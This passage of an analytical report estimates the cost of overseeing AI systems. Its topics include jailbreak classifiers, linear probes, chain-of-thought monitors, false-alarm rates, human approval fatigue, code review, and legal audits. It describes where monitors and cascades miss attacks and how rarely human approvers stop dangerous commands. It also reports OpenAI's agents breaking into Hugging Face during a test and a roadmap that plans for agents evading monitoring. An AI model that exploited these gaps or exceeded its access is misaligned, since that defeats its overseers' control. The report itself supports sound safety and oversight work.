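The best public cost figures come from a narrower kind of monitor. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that block jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful help despite its safety training. The classifiers target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a list of plain-language rules. An early prototype used a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests. An updated version refused 0.38% more requests than an unguarded model, at what Anthropic then called a moderate extra cost.

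Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the original classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this type of system with three successors. Human testers attacked each of them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

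| System | Computing, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks of prompt and reply | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier: reads the reply together with the prompt | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

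Anthropic's first change was to have a larger model read both the prompt and the reply, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. This raised the cost of monitoring by 50%.

The cascade brought the cost down by having a cheap classifier pass only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the cheap check costs *a*₁, the expensive one *a*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *q*₁, the average automated check costs

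$$a = a_1 + q_1 a_2$$

which takes the place of *a* in the formula for oversight cost. Anthropic's first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *a*₂ set to 1, the average check costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which matches the figure that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The cascade produced only part of the 5.4-fold saving over the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model with a better software pipeline cost a third as much as that classifier even when it read everything. Companies will probably find many such one-time savings in young monitoring systems.

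A cascade always costs at least as much as its first stage, so the cost here could not have fallen below 0.33 even if that stage had flagged nothing. The second stage reads only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first check catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 90%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted more false alarms at that stage because they led to a second check instead of a refusal.

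### Why a probe costs almost nothing

To cut the cost of monitoring further, Anthropic replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results, which takes little computation beyond what the model has already done.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the computation needed to monitor Gemma 3 27B, which they describe as having 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe on all layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

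With *a*₁ close to zero, nearly all the cost comes from escalated traffic. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so the average check costs 0.055, about an eighth of the cascade's 0.43. Combined with the cascade's own 5.4-fold saving, this gives the reduction of more than 40-fold that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their baseline is their own exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. Compared with the last generation, the saving is about 29-fold.

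If the last generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new overhead is 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The escalated exchanges go to a classifier of fixed size, so the percentage is higher for smaller models. On a model that needs a fifth as much computing as Opus 4.0, the same classifier would add about 5%.

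The overhead also depends on the traffic, and would nearly double if the fraction of suspicious exchanges doubled. These classifiers cover one family of dangers. A developer that ran a separate classifier for each of ten families would have an overhead of about 10%, unless the classifiers could share a model.

The new system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's comparison table gives a refusal rate of 0.073% of production traffic for the previous generation, so the drop is about a third. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one does.

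The evidence on missed attacks also leaves some doubt. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have expected 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The data therefore suggest that the large saving did not make the system much easier to break, but don't firmly establish that it became harder to break.

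Probes require access to a model's internal activations, so a company that rents a model through an interface has to use text monitors or rely on the developer. Probes also reduce the cost per output, *a*, but increase the fixed cost of each version, because each new model has different activations and needs a new probe. This trade is worthwhile when deployment is growing.

### Monitors that read reasoning

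Many agents write out a chain of thought before they act, and a monitor can read that too. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) measured the cost of this monitoring per action for four open models.

| Agent | Computing for the agent's turn (trillion operations) | Computing for the monitor | Monitor relative to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32 | 130 | 4 times |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 14 | 110 | 8 times |
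| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2.8 | 110 | 41 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.7 | 110 | 64 times |

Another linear probe, which reads the agent's internal activations, took between 56,000 and 130,000 operations, roughly one hundred-millionth of the operations in the agent's own turn.

The tasks were simulated office and software jobs in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, decided whether an important action was authorised. The monitor was a language model with no special training in monitoring. At every action, it processed about 4,000 tokens of history and reasoning, then wrote its verdict. The figures already assume that it caches the history.

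The monitor uses nearly the same amount of computing in all four rows, so the ratio varies because the agents differ. Qwen and Muse are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of theirs, so their turns take much less computing and the ratio is much higher. If an agent becomes more efficient, the ratio rises unless the monitor becomes more efficient too. If the monitor ran on a model that took a tenth of the computing, the ratios would be 0.4 to 6.4.

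Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cost a quarter as much as the model they guarded, while the monitors Fayyazi and colleagues tested cost several times as much as their agents. Most of that difference comes from the set-ups. Anthropic's classifiers were much smaller than the guarded model and trained for one purpose, so they could return a score without writing out an argument. Fayyazi and colleagues used a general model that had to reason through each case in words, and their agents were small. Their ratios are a reason for caution about using a large general model to monitor a small agent, but they don't apply to all monitoring.

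The readout takes so little computing partly because it reads a single position in the text, just before the agent writes its action. Anthropic's type of probe reads every token, but on Gemma 3 27B it would still take only about one part in 140,000 of the model's own computing.

At that position the readout was about as accurate as the monitor, though the monitor did slightly better when both were tested on the same cases. The readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the agent, and 7% to 14% of the same kinds of action when they were authorised. When Fayyazi and colleagues used each method to stop actions, at the same false alarm rate, the two prevented a similar number of violations.

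The readout was only slightly better than guessing when the agent had just read the decisive fact but had not yet planned its action. On a separate set of prompt-injection tasks, it flagged nothing until the researchers recalibrated it on 29 examples. Recalibrating takes minutes, but someone has to collect and label the examples for each new setting.

Responding to a flag also takes far more resources than the readout. In the main design, the first flag makes the agent rewrite its turn with an adjustment to its activations, which takes about a hundred million times as much computing as the check that triggered it. Later flags go to an approver, which led to between 0.015 and 0.51 approval requests per run on authorised tasks. When a model handled these and could pass unclear ones to a person, it passed on a quarter of the requests.

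Monitoring also slows the agent down if it has to wait for each verdict. The reasoning monitor took 33 seconds per call, and the readout with its surrounding software took between 0.03 and 0.1 seconds. Over 200 steps, the reasoning monitor would add almost two hours and the readout at most 20 seconds.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested another monitor of internal activations. It adds up small shifts over the whole conversation instead of judging each step separately. It needed no second model and took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, compared with 6.7 seconds for a method in which other models simulate what the agent might do next. On one benchmark it caught every attack, with false alarms on 12% of harmless conversations. On another, where the harmful steps were rarer, it raised no false alarms but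 caught only 60% to 85% of attacks. Monitors of this type therefore run quickly on several model families, but their error rates vary a great deal with the kind of attack.

### False alarms on long tasks

A false-alarm rate of 10% is common in research on monitors but would be unworkable in most businesses. Suppose 100 of a million tasks are harmful. A monitor that catches 94% of them and flags 10% of the rest produces 94 true alarms and almost 100,000 false ones. Sorting the alarms then means paying for a second model or human reviewers.

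Low rates add up too if the monitor checks every step. If each check has a chance *f* of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in *k* steps is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

At *f* = 0.05%, the rate in Anthropic's trial, a task of 200 checks has a 9.5% chance of an interruption. Keeping that chance at 1% would require a rate of 0.005% per check. The true chance is probably lower than this calculation gives, because real checks aren't independent and an agent working on a delicate subject will set off the same alarm repeatedly. But false alarms still added up in the data of Fayyazi and colleagues, where the threshold allowed for 10% false alarms per important action. On Muse, the gate went off about once in every authorised run.

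This growth doesn't necessarily raise the oversight share. A task with ten times as many steps produces up to ten times as many false alarms, but the agent also costs at least ten times as much to run. The share rises if each alarm on a long task takes longer to resolve.

Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. Pramod and colleagues tested transcripts in which the user asks for something harmful and the agent refuses. Most of the models they tried as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. A developer that wants to find malicious users may welcome such flags, but one that only wants to stop harmful actions would be paying to investigate agents that had correctly refused.

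### Monitoring inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The leading developers use the expensive kind of monitor on their own agents. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 forum post by Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reports that the company monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, then GPT-5.4 Thinking. The remaining 0.1% or less comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor gets everything the agent read and did, including its chain of thought. The more serious cases reach a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

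In the discussion below the post, Williams adds that several monitors, including older models, check every run. The post gives no cost. In the invented example above, a monitor with the same price per token as the agent adds 8% to the cost if it reads each finished transcript once, and three add about a quarter. If they reread the history at every step, the three would cost more than twice as much as the agent. One commenter pointed out that older models aren't necessarily cheaper, since OpenAI's newer models are often among its cheapest per token.

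A company can monitor most of one kind of traffic and still leave other kinds exposed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that guardrails the company already used in production would have detected the incident as unsafe, but OpenAI had not applied them to the test.

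OpenAI has since announced that it was putting "significantly more compute resources" into monitoring chains of thought so that it could intervene faster. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company also watches more closely which tools its agents use during training and how they use them. Without a figure for either monitoring or production, we can't tell whether OpenAI now devotes a larger share to monitoring relative to what it produces. The episode suggests that this share had been smaller than required, and that OpenAI changed it in response to an accident rather than a forecast.

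Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), which plans for agents that might work against their operators, says that more capable models will need "increasingly costly interventions". It sets out four levels of detection, based on how well a model could evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response, based on how much damage it could do. The cheap measures for current models include chain-of-thought monitoring and alerts after the fact. Later measures include real-time access control, monitoring of internal activations and systems for shutting agents down.

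In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) explain that at Google DeepMind a monitor may review the transcript later if an action would do little harm and can be reversed, but would have to block the action beforehand if it could do great damage. In the table of monitor designs, moving from later review to blocking means rereading the transcript at every step instead of reading it once at the end, which raises the monitoring cost from 8% to 88% of the agent's cost. Monitoring cost could therefore rise elevenfold because of a change in what agents can do, even if prices and volume stay the same. A company can limit the increase by running real-time checks only before dangerous actions, or by putting a probe in front of the expensive monitor.

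The roadmap places activation monitoring among the later measures, even though a probe needs almost no computing. The expense probably lies in research, labelled examples and engineering, most of which a developer pays for per model or setting rather than per output. Costly measures of this kind therefore need not raise the share as deployment grows.

Shah and Flynn report that a prototype has reviewed a million coding tasks after the fact. Most flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood the task or were too eager to finish it. Google DeepMind tracks coverage, the fraction of misbehaviour that the monitor catches, and the time to respond, but does not publish what it spends on monitoring. If the tasks resembled the hypothetical 200-step task, reading them all once would cost about $100,000, compared with $1.3 million for the agents' work.

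### Keeping the records

Monitors that review work after it is done need a log of it, and storing text is cheap. At about four bytes per token, the 100,000 tokens of the example task take up 0.4 megabytes. The logs of a million such tasks take up 400 gigabytes and cost about $100 a year to store, at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

Careless logging costs more. If the software saves the full prompt at every step, it stores each early message up to 200 times, and the logs for the million tasks fill 40 terabytes, which still cost less than $10,000 a year to keep. But many companies send their logs to services that index the data and charge by the volume they take in. At a hypothetical price of $2 per gigabyte, the same 40 terabytes would cost $80,000, or 6% of what the agents cost. This may be part of why some of Booz Allen's customers spent so much on storing data about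 their agents.

For a model with the dimensions that Cunningham and colleagues give for Gemma 3 27B, saving the internal activations from every layer takes about 377 kilobytes per token, almost 100,000 times as much as saving the text. The activations from a million tasks would fill 38 million gigabytes and cost $9 million a year to store, seven times the cost of the agents' work. Developers therefore have to run their probes while the model is generating text and discard the activations afterwards. To apply a better probe later to last year's traffic, they have to run the old transcripts through the model again.

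## Human review of outputs and alerts

People do two jobs in AI oversight. Some check the AI system's work, as when a programmer reads code an agent wrote or a loan officer goes through a finished file. Their workload grows with the number of outputs and the fraction they check. Others handle what monitors flag. Their workload grows with the number of flags, so a better monitor can reduce it even if the AI system does as much work as before. In the formula for oversight cost, the term *Ncqh* is the cost of handling flags. The cost of checking the work has the same form, with an escalation rate *q* of 100% because every sampled output goes to a person.

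### Does human effort have to grow with the task?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort in AI-assisted work stays proportional to the size of the task, however good the agents get. The model divides a task into *E* small decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the agent can't guess what the person wants, so the person has to spell it out. The person also verifies the results, corrects errors and splits the task into pieces that an agent can handle. Each of these activities costs a fixed amount per decision, which gives

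$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where *H* is human effort and *c*_v, *c*_c and *c*_d are the costs of verification, correction and splitting. Twice the task takes twice the effort. A better agent lowers the coefficient in brackets, but effort stays proportional to *E* unless all four terms fall to zero.

Liang simulated four cases, leaving out the cost of splitting. The unit of effort is what it takes to specify one novel decision.

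| Case | Novel decisions | Human effort per decision | Part that is verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.377 | 0.05 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.841 | 0.05 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.990 | 0.05 |
| Medium novelty, more capable agent | 30% | 0.360 | 0.02 |

At the same level of novelty, the more capable agent needs 57% less human effort. Effort grew in proportion to task size in all four cases, but the simulation was almost bound to produce this result because it draws every decision independently and uses the same effort values throughout. Liang acknowledges that the model assumes linearity. Liang also chose the values for verification effort.

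Most of this effort goes into production rather than oversight. Telling the more capable agent what to do, which counts as production, takes 0.30 of the 0.36 units. A person could direct such an agent all day and spend only a few minutes of every hour checking it.

Liang cites some outside evidence, including a 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools. The trial doesn't test the main claim, because an average slowdown can't show how effort grows with task size.

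Liang's claim that any meaningful verification has to inspect at least some fraction of the output is also too strong. It is true if every output has to be right, but to show that the failure rate is below some limit, the 3/*p* rule requires the same number of checks at any volume. Liang does allow that automatic tests can reduce verification to a fixed cost, so the claim mainly concerns work that only a person can judge.

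### How often a person has to look

Liang also works out how often a person must check on a long task. Let *p* now be the chance that a single step is right. If errors are independent, *k* steps in a row are all right with probability *p*^*k*. To keep that probability at or above a target *R*, the person has to look at least once every

$$k = \frac{\ln R}{\ln p}$$

steps. With a target of 80%, this gives the following intervals.

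| Reliability per step | Steps between checks | Checks in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | about 450 |
| 99.9% | 223 | about 45 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 4 or 5 |

Liang writes that the frequency of checks falls "only logarithmically" as agents improve, but this contradicts the formula, in which each further nine of reliability cuts the number of checks tenfold. If each nine takes about the same engineering effort, as Liang assumes, the number of checks falls exponentially with that effort. The number of checks is proportional to task length only while *p* stays the same, and agents are getting more reliable.

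Whether people take a smaller share of the cost also depends on prices. Write ε for the error rate per step, *v* for the price of a human check and *u* for the production cost of one step. For small ε the interval is about 0.22/ε steps, so

$$\frac{\text{human checking}}{\text{production}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{0.22} \cdot \frac{v}{u}$$

Human checking becomes a smaller share of the combined cost if errors per step fall faster than the price of a check rises relative to the cost of a step. The hypothetical agent's 200 steps cost $1.30, or 0.65 cents each, and a check takes two minutes at $50 an hour. Human checking is then 92% of the combined cost at 99% reliability, 53% at 99.9% and 10% at 99.99%. If steps later become ten times cheaper, the 10% share returns to 53%, because the price cut offsets the last tenfold drop in errors.

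Checking less often saves work if each check takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. If the reviewer has to read every step since the last check, an interval ten times longer means ten times as much reading per check, so nothing is saved. Longer intervals do save work when the reviewer can judge a whole stretch of work by its result, such as whether an account balances or a program passes a good test.

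Errors may not be independent either. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether past errors help predict the next one, using 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals. On both datasets, a model that took account of earlier errors predicted new ones better than one that ignored them. The evidence is exploratory, with provisional labels and only 52 incidents in the test portion of the coding data.

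If errors cluster, an agent with a given average error rate has more stretches without errors, so the formula overestimates how many routine checks are needed. The bad stretches contain several errors each, and a sensible reviewer would watch the agent closely for a while after finding the first error.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when to schedule a fixed number of reviews. In their model, the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and each review takes more effort than the last because the draft has grown. The gaps between reviews should therefore never get shorter. If the drift is a random walk and the effort of a review is proportional to the length of the draft, each gap should be longer than the last by a constant amount, for example with reviews after steps 4, 10, 18 and 28. If every review took the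 same effort, equal gaps would be best.

They report support for this from agents that write literature reviews and build web pages. The schedule suits work in which early misunderstandings spoil everything that follows. It would be a poor fit for a bank whose agent makes a payment as its last step, because the model of drift gives no extra weight to a single dangerous step. A person who rereads the whole draft at each review also goes over the same text repeatedly, as a monitor does when it rereads the transcript, but only the monitor gets a discount for cached text.

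### A company that doubled its output of code

The best field evidence on human review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data cover 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the product. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

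| | Baseline | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold. The company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

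It is uncertain how much of the extra output came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. The preferred estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories. Reviewers faced the entire increase, regardless of its cause.

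Invented review times can illustrate the possible effect on the oversight share. Suppose a review with comments takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes five, both before and after. Human review would then rise from 5.0 hours per developer per month at the baseline to 6.4 at the end, or from 3.1% to 4.0% of a 160-hour month. Keeping the original coverage would have taken 10.5 hours, or 6.6%. The company would have spent a larger share of its staff's time on review while checking a smaller part of the code.

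The increase would be smaller if measured in money, because this company's computing bill went up. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending on tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. At $50 an hour, the 6.4 hours come to 3.6% of wages and Claude Code fees together. Production doesn't always get cheaper the way the cost-disease argument assumes, at least while developers keep using more AI per change.

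After June 2025, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers put in 20% more effort. Reviewers did write about 9% more comments on the AI-written pull requests.

Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the growth in volume, more than 114 at the peak and still more than 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered, though, mainly because the company sent fewer changes through this kind of review and let software approve some of them.

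He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality under the thinner review. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than of another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not just fixing more bugs.

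These measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when users left all the code to the agent, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Users may hand over different kinds of projects from those they write themselves, so the fourfold gap between agent-written and human-written code may not come from a lack of review. The gap is still a reason to doubt that a steady rate of reversals means steady quality.

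### More code than releases

Review is one of several stages between writing code and getting it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Commits per release therefore more than doubled, and so does the checking per release if people have to check every commit.

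Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to stages where people remain the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If production gets ten times cheaper each year, as in the earlier example, this elasticity implies that checking's share of cost rises from 5% to 23% after one year and 62% after two.

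This is the closest published figure to the elasticity that the cost-disease argument needs, but the human effort it measures includes joining pieces of code and preparing a release, as well as reviewing. The extra code may also be wordier or less valuable than what developers wrote before. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. If few people want the additional software, faster reviewers wouldn't have turned much more of the code into useful releases.

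### Approvals without a close look

Coding agents also ask people to approve individual actions, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Testing whether people are paying attention requires commands that are known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software company's site, reports such a test by Anthropic. The human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an AI classifier stopped 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting the classifier at the time, and a high catch rate is not enough on its own. Users also need safe commands to go through, and a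 classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic had already described it as "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Even careless approvals are expensive compared with the agent's work. At $50 an hour, a five-second approval costs about 7 cents. If the agent in the 200-step example asks for approval 20 times, the approvals cost $1.39 and the agent's work costs $1.30. The user would pay about twice as much for the task and stop about one dangerous command in seven, at the rate in Anthropic's test. Careless review also provides weaker evidence that failures are rare. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, reviewers who notice only 13.6% of failures would need about 220,000 checks in which they find none, instead of the 30,000 needed if they noticed every failure.

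Developers' own accounts are consistent with the test. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure.

The requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files.

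People seem to take more care over larger decisions. According to Hyrax, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste rather than safety, but reviewing one plan may still be a better use of two minutes than approving 24 commands. Plans also come early in the task, when Luo and Ding's schedule puts most reviews.

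People appear to supervise AI differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the same study, the most experienced users do so in more than 40%, and the rate of interruptions also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. This takes less time per action, but they may step in too late to prevent an action that can't be undone.

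In the *SWE-chat* data, users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time and asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts. So people who rarely stop an agent may still check its output. Many of those corrections probably concern what the user wanted and have little to do with safety, so counting them all as oversight would overstate the cost of oversight.

### Half a million alerts a day

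Reviewing alerts takes much less reading per output, but the total can still be very large. If a developer's systems have a billion exchanges with users a day, a monitor flags 0.05% of them, and a person spends two minutes on each flag, the review takes about 16,700 hours a day. The flag rate comes from Anthropic's trial of its newer classifiers, which refuse requests automatically, so the human review in this example is hypothetical.

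That makes 500,000 flags a day, which would take about 16,700 hours to review, or 2,080 eight-hour shifts. At 0.38%, the rate for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, review would take about 15,800 shifts a day. The developer would need to employ more people than there are daily shifts to cover weekends, holidays and breaks.

These numbers grow in step with volume, but review's share of the combined cost of production and review doesn't have to. At $50 an hour, reviewing the flags costs 0.08 cents per exchange at the lower flag rate and 0.63 cents at the higher one. If an exchange costs one cent to produce, review makes up 8% or 39% of the combined cost. If it costs a tenth of a cent, the shares are 45% and 86%. The share therefore depends more on the cost of production and the flag rate than on the size of the workforce.

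Here too, most of the flags would be false alarms. If a fraction π of exchanges is harmful, the monitor catches a fraction *d* of those, and it flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones. With *f* at 0.05%, about 950 of the 501,000 flags are real, or one in 527. A reviewer who handles 240 flags in a shift would see a real one about every other day.

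Each real case then costs nearly $880 in reviewers' time. If harmful exchanges become ten times rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes and the cost per real case rises to about $8,800. Human review therefore looks less worthwhile when harmful exchanges are rarer, even though its total cost stays almost the same.

A cascade, in which a second automated check filters flags before people see them, can remove most of the work. If the second check forwards 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, people see about 5,900 flags a day, one in six or seven of them real, and need about 25 shifts instead of 2,080. At a cent per flag, the second check costs the developer $5,000 a day and saves more than $800,000 in wages. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both flagged the same harmless phrases, people would have far more to read.

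Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's computer systems for intrusions, have long had this problem. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target raised alerts about malware that thieves had installed. Staff decided the alerts needed no immediate follow-up, and the thieves took about 40 million card numbers. The breach shows that a correct alert is of no use if the people who receive it have learned to expect false ones, though a single case can't establish how often analysts miss real alerts.

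Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts attributed most of their unhelpful alarms to harmless events that correctly matched a detection rule, such as an administrator doing unusual but legitimate work. Detecting the same pattern more accurately wouldn't remove those alarms. The monitor would need more information about the organisation, which someone has to supply and update. The same is probably true of an AI monitor that flags a large payment when it has no record that the client is buying a house.

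### Where the reviewers come from

If companies need more human review, its price depends on how many people can do it well. That price includes both the reviewer's hourly wage and the value of the other work the reviewer could be doing. By Baumol's argument, review therefore becomes more expensive as reviewers become more productive at their other work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer working a 160-hour month produced one pull request every 7.5 hours at the baseline and every 3.6 hours at the end. Half an hour of reviewing therefore took the time needed to produce 7% of a pull request at the baseline and 14% at the end.

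There is some evidence that the extra review work falls on experienced people. Xu, Medappa and colleagues found that core developers in open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI assistant Copilot reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. The gains in output came mostly from less experienced contributors, whose code needed more rework.

The longer-term worry, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop", is that AI will take over the simple work from which future experts now learn. They cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI output stayed concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap. They also cite work suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode those skills.

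Other evidence suggests that AI can help beginners learn. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers who were given an AI assistant. The least experienced workers gained the most, and there were signs that they had learned from its suggestions. But they were still handling the conversations themselves, whereas the worry is mainly about agents that replace junior employees.

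Developers at all levels also benefited at the company in He and colleagues' study. Starting to use AI raised output by about 27% among individual contributors, the lowest grade, and by 42% among senior engineers, though the difference between those gains was not statistically significant. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained 86%. If managers who write code again also read other people's code, that could add some experienced reviewers. None of this shows whether juniors are learning to judge code well, which would take years to find out.

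Even if the worry is right, the supply of reviewers would fall slowly. Suppose people need five years to become competent reviewers and then work for 30, with equal numbers at every age. If companies halve junior hiring today, the number of competent reviewers stays the same for five years, then falls by 1.7% of its original size each year, so it is 8% smaller after ten years. The volume of code at He and colleagues' company tripled in just over a year. Any shortage of reviewers over the next few years will therefore come mainly from the growth in output. Later shortages would be hard to fix quickly because new reviewers would also need five years to become competent.

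## Outside audits, public evaluators and legal duties

Outside auditors also need skilled reviewers, but not twice as many when a developer's customers double their use. They first settle which claims to check, either with the developer or by reading the law that requires the audit. They then need access to documents, logs, staff and often the model itself. Auditors compare a sample of what the developer did with what it promised, repeat some of its tests or run their own, and write a report. The developer can usually remove trade secrets before publication.

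If ten auditors each spend 1,000 hours on an audit at $400 an hour, and computing and legal review add $1 million, the audit costs $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year and 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. The $5 million excludes the time the developer's employees spend finding records and answering questions, which the developer records as ordinary wages.

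The volume of use matters little because, by the 3/*p* rule, the auditor's sample doesn't have to grow with it. New models matter more, since each comes with its own test results and safeguards. If an auditor charges *g*₀ per developer and *g*₁ per model version, the yearly bill for *F* developers with *V* versions between them is

$$F g = F g_0 + V g_1$$

If auditing has a fixed annual cost *g*₀ of $3 million and a cost per version *g*₁ of $500,000, a developer with four versions a year pays $5 million and one with ten pays $8 million. If revenue grows from $500 million to $5 billion while the number of versions goes from four to ten, the cost of auditing falls from 1% of revenue to 0.16%.

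### Which laws require an audit

The strictest legal duty is in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for staying compliant. A developer counts as large, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law applies from January 1, 2027, but the audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

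Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that the corresponding laws in California and New York don't require an audit. It also describes an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to those who report and quarterly summaries for directors. A developer must run this channel regardless of how many customers it has. Other duties depend on releases, such as the report a developer must publish before deploying a new or substantially modified model.

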